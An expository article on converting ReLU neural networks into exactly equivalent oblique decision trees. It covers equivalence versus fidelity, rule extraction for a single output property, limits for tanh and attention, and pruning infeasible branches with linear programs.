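# Converting neural networks into equivalent decision trees, and extracting rules for a single output property

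## Networks, trees, rules and the meanings of equivalence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Trained networks often predict well, but their weights give a person little idea why a particular input led to a particular output. A decision tree predicts through a series of simple tests that a person can follow one by one. Researchers have therefore tried to derive trees, or sets of if-then rules, from trained networks. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed models that combine networks and trees, date the first attempts to the early 1990s.

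Some methods build a decision tree meant to replace the whole network. Others look for conditions under which the network produces one particular output, such as classifying an image as the digit 2. Papers on both kinds of method use words like "equivalent" and "faithful" for claims of quite different strength, so comparing the methods requires defining these terms first.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

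A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result, z. The simplest activation function for this subject is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on and outputs z when z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

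Consider a toy network that compares two thermometers in one room. Its inputs are the readings x₁ and x₂, in degrees, and it has two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between input and output:

- A = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- B = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1)

The output is y = A + B. An alarm sounds when y exceeds 2, that is, when the readings differ by more than three degrees.

An input's activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. For readings of 24 and 20, A is on and B is off. For two equal readings, both are off. A and B can never both be on, because each reading would have to exceed the other. N neurons have at most 2^N patterns, which is four here, but only three occur.

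For a given pattern the network has no non-linearity left. An on neuron multiplies its z by 1 and an off neuron multiplies it by 0, so with A on and B off the toy network computes y = x₁ − x₂ − 1. The same holds at any size. In a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and biases b₁, b₂, b₃, write D₁ and D₂ for the diagonal matrices that have a 1 for each on neuron and a 0 for each off neuron. Then

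y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which multiplies out to y = Mx + c, with M = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a constant c that collects the bias terms. This is a linear formula with a constant term, which mathematicians call affine. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, derive it for any activation function that consists of straight pieces. They leave out a final sigmoid or softmax, the functions that turn scores into probabilities, and apply it to the result afterwards.

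A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Its borders lie where some neuron's z crosses zero. Within the region, every z is an affine function of the input, so the region is convex with flat sides. A ReLU network therefore applies one affine formula in each region, and a tree can reproduce the network by finding the region an input falls in and applying that region's formula.

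### Trees, and paths as rules

A decision tree passes an input from the root node to a leaf, which holds the output. Each internal node applies a test to choose the next branch. An axis-aligned tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node (x_j > b), while an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold (w·x > b). Many papers call oblique trees "multivariate", but Li and colleagues reserve that word for trees that may also test non-linear combinations.

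The borders in the thermometer network are diagonal lines such as x₁ − x₂ = 1. One oblique test reproduces such a line. An axis-aligned tree tests x₁ and x₂ separately, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and no finite staircase matches it everywhere. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) note in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* that C5, a standard axis-aligned learner, would in theory need infinitely many rules to represent an oblique boundary. But oblique tests are harder to read when there are hundreds of inputs, because each test is then a weighted sum of hundreds of terms. Monke and colleagues concede that their exact trees may be too complex to understand directly.

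An oblique tree for the thermometers needs two tests. The root tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 1. If so, the leaf holds y = x₁ − x₂ − 1. If not, a second node tests whether x₂ − x₁ > 1. If so, the leaf holds y = x₂ − x₁ − 1, and otherwise it holds y = 0. Each path from root to leaf can be read as an if-then rule, for example "if x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₁ > 1, then y = x₂ − x₁ − 1". The leaves here hold formulas, whereas those of an ordinary classification tree hold classes.

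Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so the rules read off the tree never overlap and together cover every input. *Neural Decision Trees* (Balestriero, 2017) describes this as a partition of the input space into regions. Some of the regions may be empty. For example, a mechanical conversion of the thermometer network would include a path with both neurons on, whose tests contradict each other. A feasibility check, usually a linear program, determines whether any input can satisfy all the tests on a path.

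### Exact equivalence, observed patterns and fidelity

**Exact equivalence** means that the tree and the network give the same output on every input in a stated domain. The two-test thermometer tree has this property for all real readings. Establishing exact equivalence requires a proof, which normally uses the construction to show that every pattern that can occur has a path to a leaf with the right formula. Testing can refute the claim or expose a bug, but no number of tests can establish it when there are infinitely many inputs. Aytekin (2022) claims exact equivalence in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, stating that the tree is "equivalence and not an approximation".

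The abstract of that paper extends the result to any activation function, but for smooth functions such as tanh the equivalent tree is infinite. Aytekin treats the curve as having infinitely many straight pieces, so even a single neuron gives a tree of infinite width, and acknowledges that this might not be useful. In practice, finite exact trees are limited to networks with piecewise linear activations. Monke and colleagues report that their trees match the network up to machine precision, which is as much as software can offer, but rounding could still put an input very close to a threshold on the other side of it.

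**Equivalence on observed patterns** is weaker, though still stronger than agreement on the data points alone. Monke and colleagues run the training data through the network, record which activation patterns occur, and build only the branches for those. They say the tree maintains "mathematical equivalence", which is true within those branches. Suppose the thermometer data contain no case where the second reading is more than a degree above the first. A tree built from these data still matches the network on readings of 30 and 10, even if that pair was never recorded, because the pattern (A on, B off) occurred with other readings.

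Readings of 20 and 24 switch B on and the network sounds the alarm, but the tree has no branch for them. If the software has also dropped the test on B because only one of its outcomes ever occurred, these readings end up in the leaf y = 0 and the alarm doesn't sound. Monke and colleagues note that one can add paths for new patterns later, and Aytekin suggests treating inputs without a branch as invalid where the application permits it. Either remedy works only if the software detects that a pattern is new. So the evidence for this claim has to include a proof that the leaf formulas are right, a record of the patterns the tree covers, and an estimate of how often new inputs fall outside them.

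Some authors use "equivalent" even more loosely. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes an equivalent decision tree "for a set of decisions computed by that neural network". Taken literally, this means the tree must agree with the network on the decisions in that set but may differ from it on other inputs.

**High fidelity on samples** is a statistical claim. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which tree and network agree. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the true labels, so a tree can have perfect fidelity while copying all of a network's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues measure fidelity on test data, or on random states for a simulated sheepdog controller that had no test data, and they call a score of 100% a perfect transformation. Their exact conversion scores 100.00% on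 all twenty tasks. An ordinary C5 tree averages 99.95% on one of the same tasks without being equivalent to the network. The construction supports the claim of exactness, and the perfect scores are a useful check that the code works.

A perfect fidelity score on a sample only bounds how often tree and network disagree. If they agree on all of n independent draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate of disagreement is about 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand draws. The bound holds only for the distribution the draws came from, which matters most for rare events. If the two thermometers differ by more than three degrees once in a thousand readings, a tree with a single leaf that never sounds the alarm has a fidelity of 99.9%. Fidelity therefore needs to be measured on a held-out sample and reported with the sample's size and the source of its inputs.

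### Reading the weights or querying the network

An older division, from the 1990s, sorts methods by the information they use. Decompositional methods use the weights to work out when each neuron switches on. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn only from its outputs on queries. Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, credit Andrews and colleagues with adding an "eclectic" class for mixtures of the two. The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik used in the mid-1990s to grow a tree from a network's outputs. The distinction is still used today, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe it as white-box versus black-box access.

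A method that only queries the network cannot establish exact equivalence over continuous inputs without assumptions about the network's structure, because the network might behave differently between the queried points. High fidelity is the natural claim for such methods. Reading the weights makes exactness possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the trees of Monke and colleagues, for example, the leaf formulas come from the weights, but the data determine which leaves exist.

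### Rules for one output property

An output property, or postcondition, is a condition on the network's output, such as "the alarm sounds" or "the predicted class is 2". A targeted rule is a claim that every input meeting some precondition gives an output with that property. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, write it as Pre ⇒ Post. For the thermometers, "if x₁ − x₂ > 3, the alarm sounds" is a true targeted rule. The implication runs only one way. Readings that fail the precondition can still set off the alarm, as they do when the second thermometer is much warmer.

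Three further terms describe how much a rule captures.

- Its support is the number of examples in a dataset that satisfy both the precondition and the output property.
- Its coverage is the share of the inputs having the property that the rule captures. If the two thermometers run too warm equally often, the rule above covers half of the alarms.
- The preimage of the property is the set of all inputs, within a stated region, that produce it. The rule and its mirror image, x₂ − x₁ > 3, together describe the whole preimage of the alarm.

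A precondition can also refer to hidden neurons. For example, "If A > 2, the alarm sounds" is true because B is never negative. Gopinath and colleagues built Prophecy, a tool that finds such preconditions at an inner layer.

A targeted rule is a claim about every input that meets its precondition, so it needs the same kind of evidence as exact equivalence, but over a smaller set of inputs. A rule that a program learned from data is a conjecture until someone proves it or finds a counterexample. Proof can take a lot of computation. Vidal and Ferry point out that many verification problems of this type are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all instances efficiently. They also note that leading solvers for one common formulation, mixed-integer linear programming, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

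Gopinath and colleagues contrast their approach with work that builds a lightweight, explainable tree "functionally equivalent to the entire model". Their approach covers only one output property and only the inputs that satisfy a precondition. They argue that this allows rules that are simple yet precise.

The contrast in scope is sound and useful. The description of the whole-model side is too generous, though, as the four works they cite for it make clear:

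- Balestriero proposes a new tree-shaped architecture whose nodes are small networks, and trains it on data. There is no earlier network for it to be equivalent to.
- Boz's method DecText does start from a trained network, but Boz (2002), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, claims "high fidelity trees", which is a claim about samples.
- Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train a tree to mimic a network and say outright that it "works in a completely different way". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network classified 99.21% of test images correctly and the tree 96.76%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 2.45% of the images.
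- Aytekin alone offers functional equivalence, and that tree is lightweight only when the network is tiny. By the paper's own count, a first layer of 64 neurons already gives at least 2^64 branches before any pruning.

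## Converting a network into an exactly equivalent tree

The usual way to convert a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree is to test the hidden neurons one at a time, in the order the network computes them, and record each result. This requires no training or data because the weights alone determine the tree.

### One test for each hidden neuron

Let W₁, W₂, … be the weight matrices of successive layers and b₁, b₂, … their biases. The neurons of the first layer receive z₁ = W₁x + b₁. Each entry of z₁ is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, so checking whether it is positive is an oblique test. The root tests the first neuron, both of its children test the second, and so on to the end of the layer. The neurons within a layer can be tested in any order, because they don't feed one another.

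The second layer looks harder, since its neurons receive the outputs of the first layer, and those are not linear in x. But a path that reaches the second layer has already settled every neuron in the first. The answers fix the 0/1 diagonal matrix D₁. For every input on this path, the first layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁), and the second layer receives

z₂ = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

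The entries of W₂D₁W₁ are called effective weights. They apply directly to the original input, so each second-layer test is again an oblique test on x. Deeper layers repeat the step. If layer k receives M_k x + c_k on some path, then the next layer receives M_{k+1} x + c_{k+1}, where

M_{k+1} = W_{k+1}D_kM_k and c_{k+1} = W_{k+1}D_kc_k + b_{k+1},

starting from M₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁. The test for neuron j of layer k is whether row j of M_k, multiplied by x, plus entry j of c_k, exceeds zero. After the last hidden layer the same recursion gives the output formula, which goes into the leaf.

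D₁ differs between branches, so the same neuron appears in the tree with several different tests. Monke and colleagues work through a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons. The first layer has four possible patterns, so each second-layer neuron has four sets of effective weights.

The result is exact because D_k records what the ReLU does to every input on the path, so M_k x + c_k is the value the network computes. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) state as a theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has an oblique tree that gives the same output at every real-valued input. For an input exactly on a border, both branches lead to the same output, because a neuron with z = 0 outputs zero whether it is labeled on or off.

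Biases are easy to lose in the conversion. Aytekin leaves them out of the equations and notes that they can be included by appending a constant 1 to each layer's input. This works as long as the 1 is still 1 after each multiplication by D. Monke and colleagues ensure this by giving each weight matrix an extra row that copies the 1 forward and exempting that entry from the activation function. Villani and McBurney keep the biases separate and write out the sum that the recursion for c_k produces.

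Software that computes derivatives automatically can also find a neuron's effective weights directly, as the gradient of its z with respect to x. The constant is then z minus the gradient times x. One input from the interior of a region is therefore enough to recover every test on that region's path. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) defines its tests this way in a proof.

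Nguyen and colleagues give pseudocode that handles one leaf at a time. It reads from the leaf's path which neurons are on or off, sets the outgoing weights of the off neurons to zero, and multiplies the matrices. The printed version reverses the conditions, attaching z > 0 to the off neurons and z ≤ 0 to the on neurons, so anyone implementing it will need to swap them.

### A network with two hidden neurons

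Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Its score is y = h₁ − h₂. It predicts class A if y is positive and class B otherwise.

In matrix form, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), W₂ is (1, −1), and the output has no bias. Write d₁ and d₂ for the diagonal entries of D₁, so that d₁ is 1 when h₁ is on. The recursion gives

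y = (d₁ − d₂)x₁ + (d₁ + d₂)x₂ − d₁.

Substituting the four patterns gives the four leaves:

| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Score y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | B |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | B |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | A |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 2x₂ − 1 | A if x₂ > 1/2, otherwise B |

The network and the tree give the same output for the input (0.9, 0.6). The network computes h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, so y = 0.2. In the tree, the input reaches the last leaf, which computes 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

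The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ are the diagonals of the unit square, so each pattern occupies a triangle of area 1/4. The class is constant in three of the triangles. In the second row, y is negative because x₁ exceeds x₂, and in the third, positive because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Only the last triangle needs a further test, x₂ > 1/2.

An input gets class A exactly when x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1. Class A occurs only when h₁ is on, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1. If h₂ is also on, the last row requires x₂ > 1/2. If h₂ is off, then x₂ ≥ x₁, so 2x₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ > 1 and again x₂ > 1/2. Conversely, an input that satisfies both conditions turns h₁ on and gets class A whether h₂ is on or off. Class A covers the whole third triangle and half of the fourth, so its area is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

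So a tree with two tests, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and then x₂ > 1/2, gives the same class as the network for every input. It doesn't need to compare x₁ with x₂, as a tree for the score would, because that comparison affects how large the score is but never the class.

Whether the network predicts A for y > 0 or for y ≥ 0 affects the result, because the score is exactly zero throughout the first triangle. Using y ≥ 0 would assign that whole triangle to A and raise A's area from 3/8 to 5/8. Ties in ReLU networks can fill a region, so a converted tree has to break them the way the network does.

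### Networks with several classes

A network with more than two classes usually has one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Within a leaf, every score is an affine function of x, and so is the difference between any two scores. Comparing two classes therefore takes one more oblique test, and finding the highest of K scores adds at most K − 1 such tests to a path. A final softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the tree can omit it when only the predicted class is needed.

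Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks that choose among a few actions into equivalent trees in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*. In their small example, one hidden neuron computes max(0, x₁) and the three output scores are 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). When x₁ ≤ 0, the first class has the highest score. When the neuron is on, the third class has the highest score only if x₁ > 0.001, so the tree splits again at that value and ends with three leaves. A tree fitted to sampled outputs could easily miss the narrow range between 0 and 0.001. Chang and colleagues prove that their tree picks the same class as the network for every input, provided both break ties by the same rule.

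The trees were meant for formal verification, meaning proofs about how a controller behaves. One verification procedure ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for a simulated car climbing a hill, and up to twice as fast for a simulated pole balanced on a cart.

### Where the construction came from

Lee and Jaakkola instead used ReLU networks to train oblique trees, which are difficult to train directly because a hard yes/no split provides no useful gradient. Within a linear region, a ReLU network's output varies, but its activation pattern and derivatives stay constant. Their *locally constant network* computes its output from the pattern or the derivatives, so every input in a region gets the same output. The simplest version looks up the output in a table with one entry per pattern.

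They prove that these networks and oblique trees with constant leaves can represent the same functions. A tree of depth T becomes a network with a single layer of 2^T − 1 neurons, one for each test. Conversely, the neuron-by-neuron construction above turns a network with M neurons into a tree of depth M with 2^M leaves.

One of their example networks has two neurons. The first tests whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. The second receives the original inputs and the first neuron's output, and its z is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 when the first neuron is off and −3x₂ + 8 when it is on. The equivalent tree has three tests, but the network stores only two sets of weights. The two lower tests differ by 4(x₁ − x₂ + 1), a multiple of the root test. In general, the weights of tests at the same depth differ only by multiples of the weights of tests above them. A network with M neurons therefore cannot represent every tree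 of depth M, even though it can have as many leaves. Lee and Jaakkola think this restriction helps prevent overfitting. On Bace, a dataset of molecules, their network reached an AUC of 0.839 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.734 for the best competing method for training oblique trees. A random forest, which averages many trees, reached 0.869.

The work above concerns a special kind of network trained from scratch. But in 2020, Nguyen and colleagues applied the neuron-by-neuron construction to ordinary trained ReLU classifiers. They illustrate it with a network for exclusive or (the output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1). The resulting tree has four paths, one of which has contradictory conditions.

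Aytekin presented the same construction in 2022 for a wider range of architectures, as a way to tackle the black-box nature of neural networks. The paper's first example is a network trained to compute y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.3 where ReLU would output zero. The only change to the construction is that D contains 0.3 in place of 0. The four neurons give 16 leaves, and after the removal of redundant tests five remain:

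| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

With a single input, every test becomes a threshold and the network fits in a small table. The pieces are not symmetric around zero, so the network hasn't learned that x and −x have the same square. The last piece has no upper bound on x, so at x = 10 the network outputs about 31.9 instead of 100.

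The second example separates two interlocking crescents of points. Some regions in its tree contain no training data, though the network still assigns them a class. By Aytekin's count, the tree stores 39 numbers and the network 15, but the tree averages about 8 multiplications and additions per prediction, compared with the network's 25. This is because the tree stores the results of multiplying the layers together, so that work isn't repeated for each prediction.

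Two works from 2023 treat the construction more formally. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* treats the network as a program and executes it symbolically. The procedure carries an affine function of the input through the layers and branches at each ReLU, setting that coordinate to zero on one branch and leaving it unchanged on the other. Villani and McBurney describe their theorem as a formal proof of what Aytekin had observed, and add that finding and storing all the regions remains a challenge.

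Monke and colleagues (2025) give the most general derivation, and their algorithm for building trees from observed patterns is called RENTT. They point out that earlier work did not fully handle biases or activation functions with offsets. The second gap affects Aytekin's equations, which only multiply each z by a slope. This is enough for ReLU and leaky ReLU, whose pieces all pass through the origin, but it fails for an activation that clips z to the range from −1 to 1. When z is above 1, the slope is 0 and the output is 1, so multiplying the slope by z gives 0 instead of 1. Monke and colleagues store an offset with each slope, which makes the equations correct for any activation made of finitely many straight pieces. The clipping function has three pieces, so its nodes have three branches.

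### Convolution, pooling and recurrence

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, which is still a linear operation. Monke and colleagues flatten the image into a vector and write the layer as one matrix that repeats the filter's weights in the right places and has zeros elsewhere. The recursion then applies unchanged. The matrix has one row for each position, so every position needs its own test. A single 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and a bias, but on a 28 × 28 image it produces 26 × 26 = 676 tests. At least in the first layer, each test involves only nine pixels.

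Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. On a given path these values are affine functions of x, so comparing two of them is another oblique test. Monke and colleagues compare every pair, which takes six tests for a 2 × 2 window, and then use a matrix of zeros and ones to select the largest value. Comparing the largest value so far with the next would take only three tests on a path. Average pooling is linear and needs no tests.

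Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, only add an identity matrix to the effective weights. Aytekin also says that popular normalisation layers are linear after training and can be merged into a neighbouring layer. This is true of batch normalisation, which uses a stored mean and variance once training ends, but not of layer normalisation, which is common in language models and divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input.

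A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence and passes a hidden state from one step to the next. Unrolling it over T steps gives a feedforward network, in which every neuron gets one test per step, so the tree becomes T times as deep. The tree works only for sequences of at most T steps. Many recurrent networks also use tanh, which the exact construction can't handle.

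Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used type of recurrent network, raise a further problem because they multiply the outputs of two layers. Villani and McBurney show that this product is not linear within each region, even with ReLU activations. The product of two affine functions is generally quadratic, so the leaves hold quadratic formulas and any tests further down the tree have curved boundaries.

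### Smooth activation functions

Aytekin's claim to cover any activation function relies on an infinite tree for smooth functions. A finite tree with affine tests and affine leaves cannot match these functions exactly, because it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces and is affine on each. The graph of tanh, for example, is curved on every interval, so such a tree cannot match even one tanh neuron. The infinite tree is little help, because each of its pieces is a single point, and a tree with a separate branch for every value of z amounts to a table of the function.

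Tanh can be approximated with finitely many pieces, but this creates a very large number of branches. Replacing it with twelve straight pieces of equal width between −3 and 3, and a constant on either side, keeps the error below 0.025 everywhere. Each neuron then has fourteen branches, so ten neurons allow 14^10, or about 290 billion, combinations before any pruning. Later layers can also amplify the error. Monke and colleagues conclude that building trees from this kind of approximation isn't feasible. Aytekin suggests using quantised activations with only a few pieces. The resulting tree is exactly equivalent to the altered network but only approximately equivalent to the original.

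Lee and Jaakkola faced the same conflict in training. They started with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU, and gradually replaced it with ReLU so that the final model was a true tree. A variant that kept softplus throughout training scored higher on Bace (0.854 against 0.839), but its regions are only approximately constant and it has no exactly equivalent tree.

### Attention

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the design behind current language models, lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. Let the rows of a matrix X be the vectors for the successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One attention head computes

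softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d) XW_V,

where the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned and d is a fixed number. The softmax turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head then takes weighted averages of the rows of XW_V.

The linear-test construction fails for attention even before the softmax. A ReLU layer multiplies the input by fixed weights, but attention multiplies XW_Q by XW_K, which both depend on the input, so the scores are quadratic in X. The boundary where one token's score overtakes another's is therefore generally curved. Like tanh, the softmax is smooth and not piecewise linear, and its output then multiplies the input again.

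In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) study the limit in which the softmax becomes a hard choice of the highest-scoring token. They recover flat-sided regions, but only by holding the keys (the rows of XW_K) fixed while the query varies. In real self-attention, the keys change with the input. They also show that, with fixed keys, the error from replacing the softmax with the hard choice shrinks exponentially with distance from the regions' borders. This might support an approximate tree in a restricted setting, but it doesn't give an exact one.

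Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that there is no limit to how steeply the output of attention can change, so no finite tree with linear leaf formulas can match it exactly over unbounded inputs. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, the output at the first token changes with that token at a rate of 2as²/3 + 1/3, where a is a constant that depends on the weights. The first term is about 67a when s = 10 and about 6,700a when s = 100. A finite tree has finitely many leaf formulas, so there is a limit to how steep they can be. A tree that matches attention must also be continuous, and a continuous tree can never change faster than its steepest leaf formula. On a bounded set of inputs, attention also has a maximum steepness, so this argument no longer applies, but the function is still curved and a finite tree can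 only approximate it.

Researchers who verify transformers therefore work with bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the softmax above and below by simpler functions, and notes that the products in attention are also hard to handle. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds for both the products and the softmax, and says that transformer verification is still at a very early stage. Such bounds can prove that an output stays within some range, but they don't yield a tree that computes the same output.

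Part of a transformer may still be convertible. It has small feedforward networks between its attention layers, and one can separately convert each of these that uses ReLU into an exactly equivalent tree. The tree's tests refer to the vector that enters the feedforward network, which earlier layers have transformed, and not to the words of the text.

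## Removing branches that no input reaches

If a conversion tests every hidden neuron on every path, each neuron doubles the number of leaves. A network with 32 hidden neurons gives 2^32 leaves, about 4.3 billion, before adding any tests that compare the output scores. Often, no input can reach most of these leaves because the tests on their paths contradict each other. Removing these empty leaves doesn't change the result for any input, so the smaller tree is still exactly equivalent to the network. Some software also removes branches that inputs could reach but that no example in a dataset did. This shrinks the tree much more, but the tree is then equivalent to the network only on the patterns observed in that dataset.

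### How many combinations can occur

Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat border in the input space. With two inputs the border is a line, and with three it is a plane. Together, the borders cut the space into pieces, one for each on/off combination that can occur in the first layer.

Suppose there are two inputs and n − 1 lines are already in place. A new line crosses each of them at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most n segments. Each segment splits one existing region in two, so the new line adds at most n regions. The plane starts as a single region, so 32 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529 regions. That is about one in eight million of the 2^32 combinations.

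The same argument works in d dimensions. The new border has d − 1 dimensions, and the existing borders cut it into pieces, each of which splits one region. If R(n, d) is the largest possible number of regions, then

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

and the solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For 32 neurons and four inputs the sum is 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449. These are maximums. The two borders in the thermometer network are parallel, for example, so it has three regions where the formula allows four.

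Deeper layers multiply the number of patterns that can occur. Within one region of the first layer, the effective weights are constant, so the second layer's borders are also flat and the same formula applies. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons each can produce at most 529 × 529 = 279,841 patterns, out of 2^64 combinations (about 18 billion billion).

These savings disappear as the number of inputs grows. With 32 or more inputs, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^32. All these combinations occur if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, because some input then produces any given set of z values for the 32 neurons. Even a small image has hundreds of inputs. Limits on the inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, may still rule out some combinations, but the count no longer guarantees any savings.

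### Checking a path with a linear program

Each test on a path is a linear inequality in the inputs, so a feasibility check is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, call it a "fake" linear program because its objective is the constant zero. The solver only has to determine whether a solution exists.

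A neuron is on when z > 0, but linear programs allow only ≥ and ≤. Logemann and Veith therefore relax the strict inequalities and note that the case of equality then needs a separate check. Without that check, pruning would remove nothing from the tree for the previous section's two-neuron network, because every empty leaf satisfies the relaxed conditions. For example, the path on which h₁ is off, h₂ is on and the score is positive requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ > 0, which is impossible. The relaxed conditions, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, both hold when x₁ = x₂, so the solver would report a solution and the leaf would stay.

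A slack variable t solves the problem. The program becomes:

- maximise t, with t ≤ 1
- subject to a·x + b ≥ t for each test a·x + b > 0 that the path answers with yes
- a·x + b ≤ 0 for each test that it answers with no
- and any limits on the inputs.

Some input follows the path if and only if the largest possible t is positive. In the example, adding x₁ − x₂ ≥ t and x₂ − x₁ ≥ t gives 0 ≥ 2t, so t cannot be positive and the leaf can be removed. Logemann and Veith use a similar program elsewhere in their method to check whether a region has an interior.

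The software has to check each branch before adding it to the tree, so that an infeasible branch never gets any descendants. Building the full tree first and pruning it afterwards would mean storing all 2^32 leaves. With two inputs and 32 first-layer neurons, the growing tree has at most 1 + k(k + 1)/2 branches after k neurons. Over the whole layer, this adds up to at most 5,488 combinations of a branch and a neuron, each needing two checks. About 11,000 linear programs over the two inputs are therefore enough, and a laptop can solve them easily.

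Solvers work with rounded numbers, so they can give the wrong answer about whether a very thin region is empty. Keeping an empty branch makes the tree a little larger, but deleting a branch that some input can reach breaks the equivalence. Software should therefore keep a branch whenever the largest t is too close to zero to determine whether the region is empty.

### From eight leaves to three

In the two-neuron network, h₁ is on when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and h₂ is on when x₁ > x₂. The network predicts class A when its score is positive and class B otherwise. To predict the class, a tree tests h₁, then h₂, then the sign of the score, so it has eight leaves before pruning.

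Feasibility checks remove three of the eight leaves, leaving five. The score cannot be positive when h₁ is off, whether h₂ is on or off, and it cannot be zero or negative when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. When both neurons are on, the score can have either sign, depending on whether x₂ > 1/2.

Two of the five leaves are siblings with the same class, because when h₁ is off, the class is B whether h₂ is on or off. Merging them removes the test on h₂ from that branch and reduces the tree to four leaves. If the tree tested h₂ before h₁, no sibling leaves would have the same class and all five would remain, even though the order of neurons within a layer makes no difference to the network.

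The smallest equivalent oblique tree has three leaves and tests x₁ + x₂ > 1 and then x₂ > 1/2, as the previous section showed. Two leaves are not enough, because the border between the classes has a corner and a single test gives a straight border. Merging siblings cannot produce this tree, since no two siblings in the four-leaf tree are equal. Producing it requires moving the test x₂ > 1/2 above the test on h₂. When x₂ > 1/2, the class is A on both sides of the h₂ test, so those leaves merge. When x₂ ≤ 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ must exceed x₂, so h₂ is always on and its test is unnecessary.

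The conversion tests the neurons in the order the network computes them, even when a neuron has no effect on the class, and doesn't make such rearrangements. Even an exactly equivalent tree with no empty branches can therefore be larger than it needs to be, and its size doesn't show how complicated the network's decisions are.

### Three splitting rules for controllers

Chang and colleagues build feasibility checks into their conversion of networks that choose among a few actions. At each node, the algorithm considers the set of inputs that can arrive there and applies the first of three rules that fits:

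1. If some hidden neuron is on for part of this set and off for the rest, split on that neuron.
2. If every hidden neuron is settled but different classes have the highest score in different parts of the set, split on the difference between two of the scores.
3. Otherwise the class is the same throughout the set, so make the node a leaf.

A neuron that is always on or always off within the set gets no node. If it is always on, the algorithm carries its formula forward to the next layer, and if it is always off, the algorithm carries forward zero. The algorithm follows the left-hand branches down to a leaf and then backtracks to build the others.

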